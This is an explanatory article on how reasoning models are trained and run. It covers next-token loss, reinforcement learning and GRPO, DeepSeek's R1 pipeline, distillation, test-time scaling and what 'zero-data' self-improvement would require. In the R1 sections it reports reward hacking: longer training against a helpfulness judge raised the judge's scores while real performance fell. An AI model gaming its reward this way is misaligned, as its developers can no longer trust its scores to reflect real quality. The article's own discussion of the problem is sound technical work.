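# How Reasoning Models Differ from Standard Language Models, and What Self-Improvement Without External Data Would Require

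## Background: next-token prediction, reinforcement learning and the meaning of "external data"

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a piece of text. Developers build a standard one by training a neural network on a very large body of existing text, most of it written by people. A reasoning model usually has the same internal design, but further training, mostly by reinforcement learning, has taught it to write out intermediate steps at length before its final answer. Much of the text used in this further training comes from the model itself, which raises the question of whether a model could keep improving without new data from outside. Researchers disagree, partly because they use "external data" and "self-improvement" to mean different things.

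### Tokens, Transformers and base models

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, often a word or part of a word. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, but its size varies between models. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), a study of how models look things up in long inputs, compares a model that has 32,768 tokens with one that has 256,000. Both split a phone number into ten single-digit tokens, but they may split a person's name differently.

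A language model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each token the model generates becomes part of its input at every later step. If the program draws "all", the probability of "the" as the next word rises to 0.77.

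A model need not choose each token exactly according to its predicted probabilities. Teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) contrast greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, with sampling at a chosen "temperature". A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often. With sampling, the same prompt yields different outputs on different runs, and reinforcement learning depends on this variation.

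The network that computes the probabilities is usually a Transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list at one position take in information from earlier positions, and further arithmetic then transforms the result. The output of the top layer at the last position gives the probabilities for the next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network carries out the same number of successive steps for every token, however hard it is to predict. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes a small model the size of OpenAI's older GPT-2, with 12 layers, lists of 768 numbers and 124 million weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Some language models are not Transformers, including both models in *Beyond State Capacity*. They use a design called Mamba-2, which carries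 forward a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of drawing on each one separately.

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. This teaches it more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin point out that completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires factual knowledge. Developers often follow this training with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with suitable responses. It is still learning to predict text that someone has supplied.

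### The next-token loss

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. For one token it is

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the textbook sentence continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that had put probability 1 on the right token would have a loss of zero. The training program averages the loss over many tokens, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the average, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself contains the right answer.

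The GPT-2-size model in *Nothing from Something* finished training with a loss of 2.99 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% on the true token. By comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 32,768 would have a loss of 10.4. Training took 98,000 steps, each covering 480 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 48 billion tokens.

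No amount of training brings the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Write P for the true distribution of next tokens in the training text and Q for the model's. The average loss is then

H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

H(P), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text itself is and does not depend on the model. KL(P‖Q) measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the text, and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the distribution of the text it was given, including common mistakes. If most writers make the same mistake in a sum, the model minimises its loss by assigning the highest probability to that wrong answer.

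### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works without a target text. The model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The rule that chooses actions is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*, describe the method as learning by experience instead of by copying training data.

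Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, of a course on training language models, gives a simple case. The problem is to add up all the primes below 20. A program extracts the model's final answer, and the reward is 1 if that answer is 77. Suppose the model makes four attempts and one of them ends in 77. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. A common kind of update scores each attempt by its distance from the average, so the correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. It then adds up, over the four attempts,

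A(y) × ∇ log π(y | x),

and moves the weights in that direction. Here x is the problem, y is an attempt, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that attempt, A(y) is the attempt's score relative to the average, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise the logarithm fastest. The attempt that reached 77 becomes more probable, and the others less so.

Next-token training uses the same gradient. It sets A to 1 for every text, and it takes the texts from a dataset, whereas reinforcement learning takes them from the model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write out the two objectives, which in slightly simplified form are:

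- prediction: minimise the average of −log π(y* | x), where the answer y* comes from a dataset;
- reinforcement learning: maximise the average of the reward r(y), where the answer y comes from the model.

Next-token prediction trains a model to match a given distribution, while reinforcement learning changes which of the model's own outputs are likely. If all four attempts at the prime sum fail, every score equals the average, so the weights do not change. A correct method that the model never samples is not directly reinforced. Researchers disagree about whether this limits reinforcement learning to abilities the base model already has.

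In the prime sum example, the reward comes from a checker, a program that tests an answer by fixed rules. Lambert contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where no fixed rule decides what a good answer is. The reward then has to come from a judge, usually a second model trained on people's preferences between answers, and its scores are not guaranteed to be right.

The two methods differ in their training signal and can use the same network design. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two identically designed Transformers side by side, both from random starting weights. One writes short computer programs, and the other learns to predict their output with the ordinary next-token loss. The program-writer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a high reward when a program's output would push the predictor further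 in the direction it has recently been learning.

### What counts as external data

When a model writes its own training text, text is no longer the only outside input worth counting. A system that its makers call self-improving may draw on any of these:

- Starting weights. Almost every such system begins from a model already trained on human writing, and so begins with that writing's facts, language and worked solutions.
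- Facts about the world that no computation could supply, such as who won an election. Cowsik and colleagues call these contingent information.
- Problems to work on.
- Correct answers to those problems. These usually cost more to collect than the problems do.
- A checker, such as a proof checker or a program that runs code. It may bring in no new observations, but people wrote its rules, and its verdicts do not depend on what the model believes.
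- A judge trained on human preferences.
- Human choices of settings and stopping points: the reward formula, the size of each update, the instructions in the prompt, when to end the run and which version to keep.

Papers that claim "zero data" usually remove only some sources of external data. The meaning of "zero" has also changed. According to Zhao and colleagues, it first meant applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with a collection of problems and answers but no worked solutions to imitate. *LongZero* (2026) describes later work that also removed the problems and had the model propose its own. Zhao and colleagues did this with programming tasks. Their model writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on that input to compute the correct answer. They describe this as training "without relying on any external data", but the starting weights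 came from Qwen, a family of models pretrained on ordinary text, and training used the interpreter throughout.

Other systems rely on other external inputs. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an instruction-tuned model, scores its answers with a ready-made judge, and uses a long prompt, written by the researchers, that tells the model how to set tasks. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a ready-made judge but continues training it inside the loop. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) learn "without training data" but get their facts from a search engine and the documents it searches.

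*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines the zero-data regime as one that starts from nothing but a base model, so the base model itself does not count as external data. This convention is reasonable for a researcher who wants to save the cost of human labelling, since the weights already exist and the labels do not. But it is a poor guide to whether a model could keep learning with no outside information, because the weights may already hold most of the information that later training brings out.

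Cowsik and colleagues come much closer to using no external data at all, since even their model's weights start out random. The remaining outside influence comes through human choices. They picked the reward formula after trying several at small scale, and they tuned settings such as the learning rate by measuring the predictor's loss on real web text and DNA sequences. They acknowledge this as "limited leakage". The leakage is narrow because no real data entered a weight update, but real data did help decide which runs counted as good.

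The timing of an input also matters. Starting weights are supplied only at the beginning, while a search engine can supply new facts in every round. In the strict sense, a closed loop receives nothing from outside once it has started. Chen and colleagues instead use "closed loop" to mean a system that applies its own changes without human review, so a loop with a live search engine could still count as closed by their definition.

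### Three senses of self-improvement

The phrase "self-improving" can mean that a model gets better, that it gets better through its own outputs, or that it gets better at improving itself, and each of these claims requires different evidence.

A higher score than the previous version's on the same test is enough to show that a model has improved. Any successful training run can produce this result, including one that uses only textbooks as training data.

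A model can improve by training on its own outputs and still depend on external data. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model samples the answers it trains on, but people may have supplied every problem and reference answer. Methods also differ in whether the gain lasts. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods in which a model criticises and revises a single answer from methods that change its weights or permanent tools. Revising a single answer does not improve how the model handles later tasks.

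Getting better at improving oneself is the oldest of these ideas and the most ambitious. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined machines designing ever better machines, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined recursive self-improvement as the kind that expands a system's capacity to improve and does not merely raise its performance on tasks. Liu and colleagues make the distinction precise with a formula for one round of improvement,

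X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where X is the thing being improved, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, meaning whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes. X can rise for many rounds while I stays the same. Recursion requires I to get better too. Self-play, in which a model sets its own problems and then solves them, is an awkward case. The problem-setter is part of the improver and does change, while the reward formula and the update rule stay as people wrote them. Liu and colleagues put Absolute Zero in the second of seven stages on the way to recursive self-improvement, under ordinary model training.

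Rising scores cannot settle whether a system has become better at making improvements, and neither can a slowdown, since the remaining gains may be harder to get. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore holds the task fixed and defines recursive gain as a system helping to build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and similar machines, also specifies controls. The same system revises itself once using what it learned from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge withheld. The successor has to outperform its parent, and comparing the two revisions isolates what the acquired knowledge contributed.

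Few studies include tests of this kind. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all the papers in their survey improve a system against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing the results. A separate survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finds that some systems get better at producing updates in limited settings, but that no study has established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

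Recursive self-improvement is also different from improving without external data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as AI speeding up its own research and development, and such a process could run new experiments and gather new data at every step. In contrast, the two networks of Cowsik and colleagues train on no outside text, but people chose their reward formula and update rule, and the networks cannot change either.

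## How a reasoning model is trained and run

A reasoning model normally keeps the Transformer it started with and still produces one token at a time. It differs from a standard model in the training that follows next-token prediction and in how much text it writes before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek that wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working per problem on a competition mathematics test set. GPT-4o, a standard model from OpenAI, wrote 711 tokens per problem. Each extra token requires another pass through the network, so a longer answer uses more computation.

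### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Language models could write out their working before anyone trained them to do it. In 2022 Wei and colleagues found that large models do better at arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems when the prompt leads them to produce intermediate steps, which became known as a chain of thought, before the answer. Kojima and colleagues showed in the same year that simply instructing a model to "think step by step" has a similar effect. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the model benefits only when it is prompted this way.

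STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, trains a model on its own reasoning. People supply problems with known answers, and the model samples a chain of thought and an answer for each problem. A program keeps the samples whose final answer matches the known one and discards the rest. The model trains on the kept samples with the ordinary next-token loss, and the loop repeats with the improved model. This amounts to a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the model learns nothing from wrong attempts.

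OpenAI launched o1, the first commercial reasoning model, in September 2024 but published little about its training. DeepSeek released its own model, R1, in January 2025 with the weights and a paper on its training, and *Nature* later published a revised version of the paper. The core of the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model samples answers and an automatic check scores them, for example by comparing them with a known answer or running a test suite.

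### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning straight from a base model

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them to compute each token. DeepSeek had pretrained this base on next-token prediction, using 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It trained the first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave it no advice on how to reason.

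The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer, or if a submitted program passed its tests, and 0 otherwise. The format part rewarded correct use of the markers. DeepSeek's roughly 80,000 reasoning problems covered mathematics, programming, multiple-choice science and logic puzzles. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they had no dependable way to check them automatically. They also used no judge for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

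At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. DeepSeek estimates that this cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour. The estimate excludes pretraining the base model.

During training, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, so pass@1 is accuracy on a single try. On MATH, a set of problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early in the run and stayed there.

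The answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. No part of the reward was given for length, but Guo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". They capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the cap, and they report that accuracy and length both jumped at that point. The higher cap may also have contributed to the paper's best-known observation, an "aha moment" at which the model began to write "wait" and go back over its steps. "Wait" was rare early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000, close to when the cap changed. A broader count of words such as "however", "mistake" and "check" is better evidence of a gradual change, since it rose five- to sevenfold over the whole run.

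The habit of reflection could have come from the pretraining text. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on web pages and e-books, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. As a control, they applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1 was released. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. So the method does not depend on text copied from an earlier reasoning model.

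### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek's update rule is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a problem x, the model samples a group of G attempts, y₁ to y_G, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. Training then adjusts the weights to raise

J = (1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ],

averaged over many problems, where

- Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
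- ρᵢ = π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x)
- Dᵢ = π_ref(yᵢ | x) / π(yᵢ | x) − ln[ π_ref(yᵢ | x) / π(yᵢ | x) ] − 1.

Aᵢ, the advantage, is the score relative to the average from the prime sum example, now divided by the group's own spread.

The ratio ρᵢ compares the model being updated, π, with the slightly older version that generated the attempts, π_old. Sampling is slow, so DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at once and split them across 16 successive updates, which means π differs from π_old after the first update. The ratio starts at 1 and rises as an attempt becomes more probable under π. While the ratio is 1, and ignoring the last term, the update follows the familiar rule of moving the weights along A × ∇ log π.

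The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and taking the minimum limits how much the objective can gain from one batch. A good attempt stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1 + ε, and a bad one stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, so a good attempt could become 11 times as probable before the limit took effect. The lower limit was −9, which had no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

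The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. Dᵢ is zero when both models give the attempt the same probability and positive otherwise, and on average it equals the KL divergence between them. The weight β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to the original base model.

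Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Apart from rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

More generally, if a share p of the G attempts succeed, each correct attempt gets +√((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success in 16 attempts gets +3.87, while each of 15 successes in 16 gets only +0.26, so rare successes are reinforced most strongly. The total over all correct attempts is G√(p(1 − p)), which is greatest when the model succeeds half the time.

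A group in which all 8 attempts succeed teaches the model as little as one in which all 8 fail, because every advantage is zero in both cases. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Only the penalty remains, and it carries no information about the problem. R1-Zero could still learn something about formatting from a group of wrong answers if some used the markers and others did not. If a model solves a hard problem only 1% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail in 85% of groups of that size, so the model will usually learn nothing from that problem.

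GRPO replaced an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs a second network of about the same size to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. Guo and colleagues object to the extra computation this requires. They also argue that the prediction is difficult, because a model that writes long working may later contradict its own first steps. In their comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its default setting but came close after tuning.

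### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning mixed English with Chinese and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model in four stages, alternating imitation learning with reinforcement learning.

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators recast some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more on that pattern, and people checked the output. The base model then trained on these examples, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data.
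2. Next came reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with GRPO and rule-based rewards. A new reward for language consistency measured the share of words in the working that belonged to the right language.
3. The resulting model wrote many solutions to a larger set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. Some of these included no working at all: the right response to "hello" is a short greeting.
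4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning with general requests. Trained judges scored helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 steps.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes the third stage as further training of the second-stage model. Guo and colleagues instead report that the third stage started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. By their account, the final model learned from the second-stage model only through the solutions that model generated.

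The table shows the model's scores at each stage. Codeforces is a programming contest site with chess-style ratings. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format, and ArenaHard uses a judge model to compare answers to open-ended requests. DeepSeek-V3 is the standard instruction-tuned model that DeepSeek made from the same base model.

| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
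|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 39.2% | 1134 | 86.1 | 85.5 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 1534 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 1687 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 1746 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 (final) | 79.8% | 2029 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Despite its extra training stages, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. It did worse on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, scoring 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%. The polished examples in stage 1 reduced accuracy, which later reinforcement learning had to restore. The longer pipeline mainly improved programming, instruction following and how pleasant the answers were, while the gain in mathematics had come almost entirely from practice against a checker. R1 also scored 75% on AIME 2025, a contest held after its training, so memorised answers cannot explain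 much of its performance.

DeepSeek deliberately used the judges only briefly in stage 4. When it trained for longer against its helpfulness judge, the judge's scores kept rising while results on Codeforces fell. This is called reward hacking, where the model learns to produce answers that score well without being good. According to the survey, preference rewards work at this stage only because the earlier stages have made the reasoning robust.

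Some of R1's apparent personality also comes from these choices. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 often writes "I" because DeepSeek thought users would find first-person reasoning more engaging. Guo and colleagues caution that the vivid style reflects their engineering and should not be taken as a sign of human-like intelligence.

### Rewarding the result or the steps

R1's reasoning reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. Every token in an attempt therefore gets the same advantage, including those in faulty steps. For example, an attempt at the prime sum might count 9 and 15 as primes and leave out 11 and 13. These mistakes cancel, so the total is still 77, and training reinforces the faulty steps along with the correct ones.

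A process reward scores each step and could penalise such an attempt. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried training a network to do this, but abandoned it for large-scale reinforcement learning. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins. Models are unreliable at marking intermediate steps, and having people mark them is too expensive. The scoring network is also one more thing the trained model can learn to exploit. They did find the network useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and they do not regard their failure as proof that process rewards cannot work.

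Another failed attempt is more relevant to self-improvement. DeepSeek tried to apply Monte Carlo tree search to written reasoning. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had improved by using this method to search through possible moves, with the help of a value network that estimates who is winning, and then training on the results. Text is harder to search than a board game because any token in the vocabulary can come next, so the possibilities multiply far faster. When DeepSeek limited the branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek was also unable to train a good enough value network, because it is hard to estimate the worth of a half-finished argument. Search guided by a ready-made value network could still improve individual answers, but DeepSeek could not get the search and the network to repeatedly improve each other.

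### Distilling reasoning into smaller models

Distillation can also produce a reasoning model. A smaller model trains on text written by a stronger one, using the ordinary next-token loss. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on the 800,000 examples from stage 3 of R1's training, without reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with GPT-4o's 9.3%. On general science questions, it scored 33.8%, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%.

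A direct comparison favours distillation for models of modest size. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion weights, more than 10,000 steps of R1-Zero-style reinforcement learning, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% when trained on R1's solutions instead. In earlier reinforcement learning experiments on base models with 7 and 16 billion weights, answers became repetitive as they got longer, and accuracy on AIME did not improve. The success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that a base model's strength in mathematics can partly make up for its small size.

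Distillation and reinforcement learning differ greatly in their reliance on external data, even when the finished models behave alike. A distilled model gets its reasoning from outside, as complete solutions written by a better model. It can catch up with its teacher using little compute, but someone has to produce the teacher first. Guo and colleagues conclude that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

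### Spending more computation on an answer

After training, a developer can still improve a model's results by letting it do more computation per question, a practice known as test-time scaling. One way is to have the model write a longer chain of thought. R1 adjusts the length by itself. It solved 61.8% of 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, using fewer than 7,000 tokens of working on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. On a question such as 1 + 1, it used fewer than 100. Guo and colleagues still saw it write far too much on simple questions.

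The other way is parallel sampling, in which the model answers the same question many times and a program picks one answer, for example by majority vote. Standard models can do this too, but GPT-4o gained little from it. It solved 24.7% of the contest problems on a single try, and a vote over 16 tries hardly helped. Those 16 tries take about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 uses on average. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 tries raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%.

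Guo and colleagues attribute this to the independence of the samples. A second attempt cannot build on the first, whereas later steps in a long chain of thought can correct earlier ones. Voting also fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. GPT-4o and R1 come from different companies and use different base models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer match for R1, and its 39.2% on AIME is still about half of R1's score.

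The two methods work well together. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 64 samples raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%, and its pass@64, the share of problems it solved in at least one of 64 samples, was 90.0%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the last two figures differ by one problem, which R1 solved at least once but usually got wrong. Recovering that answer would require a checker with the answer key or, without the key, a judge that can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

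### How frontier models handle reasoning in late 2026

Developers at first let users control reasoning with a thinking budget, a set number of tokens for the model to use before answering. Google Cloud describes the budget on Gemini 2.5 and earlier models as a soft limit. Setting it to 0 turned off separate reasoning on Gemini 2.5 Flash, although, according to Google Cloud, reasoning-style text could still appear in the answer. Users could not turn off reasoning on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

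Since then the main developers have moved to coarse levels of reasoning, and the model determines how much to write within each level. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, introduced a setting for the maximum depth of reasoning. Anthropic's Claude models changed over several versions, according to the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Claude Opus 4.5 required a fixed budget, Opus 4.6 accepted one but marked the option for removal, and Opus 4.7 allowed only what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* states that this method reliably performs better than a fixed budget. AWS sells access to these models, but the claim is consistent with R1's uneven use of tokens.

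OpenAI's scale of reasoning effort runs from "none" through "medium" to "max", though the available levels vary by model. According to OpenAI, a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Users of its programming interface pay for these tokens but cannot read them. Users can also set a hard cap on output, but a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning may return no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when first trying the models.

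An effort level controls more than the length of the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, it also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before reporting back. Runs at different levels may therefore differ in the information the model gathered as well as in how long it reasoned.

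Much of that information comes from tools. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but current models call tools in the middle of their reasoning. The model writes a request in a fixed format, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This requires the earlier reasoning to remain in the input, so OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* tells developers to send it back with the tool's result. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes that model reasoning further, or calling other tools, while the first one runs. Tool use is a large change for the question of external data, because a chain of thought that includes search results contains facts that the model did not generate.

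Some commercial models also work in parallel. OpenAI sells a "pro" mode, set separately from the effort level, that does more model work on a question before giving one final answer. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to divide a task among subagents, which are copies of the model or other models working at the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 started subagents to review its own work in programming tasks at high effort, which its predecessor did not do on the same tasks.

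The top models in these product lines now rarely come in a separate standard version. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets its reasoning effort to "none". Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer tries to turn thinking off or set a fixed thinking budget, and the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 also always uses adaptive thinking. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high reasoning levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no way to switch reasoning off. Reasoning is off by default in the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

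A model whose adaptive thinking is "always on" can still reply without long working, because Anthropic describes adaptive thinking as the model deciding, for each request, whether to reason and how much. DeepSeek had begun to teach R1 this behaviour by including greetings without any working among its training examples. One model now covers the whole range from the quick mode to the extended mode.

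The option to run without reasoning remains mostly on models built for speed and low cost. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still accept an effort setting of "none", as does GPT-6 Sol, though the newer GPT-6.1 Sol does not. A reasoning model set to "none" is a poor substitute for a standard model in an experiment, because the setting removes the written reasoning but leaves in place whatever reinforcement learning did to the weights. Comparing "none" with "high" therefore measures the value of writing the steps out. To measure what the training itself contributed, researchers have to compare a reasoning model with its base model, so they depend on developers releasing both.

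## What writing out intermediate steps lets a model compute

A Transformer that has to answer immediately can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. Writing out intermediate steps removes that limit, so it can change which problems the model can solve as well as how often it solves them.

### Serial work per token

A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, each using the result of the one before. In a 12-layer network, the longest such sequence passes through 12 layers. A longer input gives each layer more to combine in parallel but does not lengthen this sequence.

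Writing out tokens avoids this limit because the program feeds each one back into the network's first layer. Another 12 layers can then build on a result that took 12 layers to compute. With 1,000 tokens of working, the longest chain of computation runs through about 12,000 layers.

### Tracking swaps of five objects

Put five objects in a row and repeatedly swap the contents of two positions. A model that writes the row after each swap produces something like this:

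| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 4 | D E C B A |
| 3 and 5 | D E A B C |
| 2 and 3 | D A E B C |
| 1 and 2 | A D E B C |

Each row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so a shallow network can compute it. The thousandth row takes no more layers than the first.

A model that answers immediately has to work out the last row from the list of swaps in a single pass. If there are more swaps than layers, it cannot apply them one by one. It could merge neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then merge neighbouring pairs of those, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 rounds for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the model has layers.

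With only two objects, the model can take a shortcut and just count the swaps, since an odd number reverses the pair and an even number restores the original order. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for five objects, and most complexity theorists believe there is none.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this task in which each step can rearrange all five objects. They trained Transformers from random weights on freshly generated examples. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Transformers that wrote the running result after each rearrangement solved the task well.

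The networks with a chain of thought also had more to learn from, since their training examples included every intermediate result. Li and colleagues controlled for this by training other networks to predict the same intermediate results at the matching input positions, without feeding those results back in. These networks still did much worse on the five-object task. A network can add numbers modulo 7 largely in parallel, and even shallow networks trained this way did well at that task on inputs of moderate length. So the advantage on the five-object task came mainly from feeding the results back.

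### What the theorems establish

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. Four classes matter here:

- TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in n, and a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs.
- NC¹ contains problems for circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of n, as in the pairwise merging of swaps.
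- L contains problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of n.
- P contains problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is polynomial in n.

Each class contains the ones before it, though nobody has proved that any class is strictly larger than the one before it. Under common assumptions about arithmetic precision, a Transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking the result of a list of rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth Transformer of this kind can track lists of every length in one pass.

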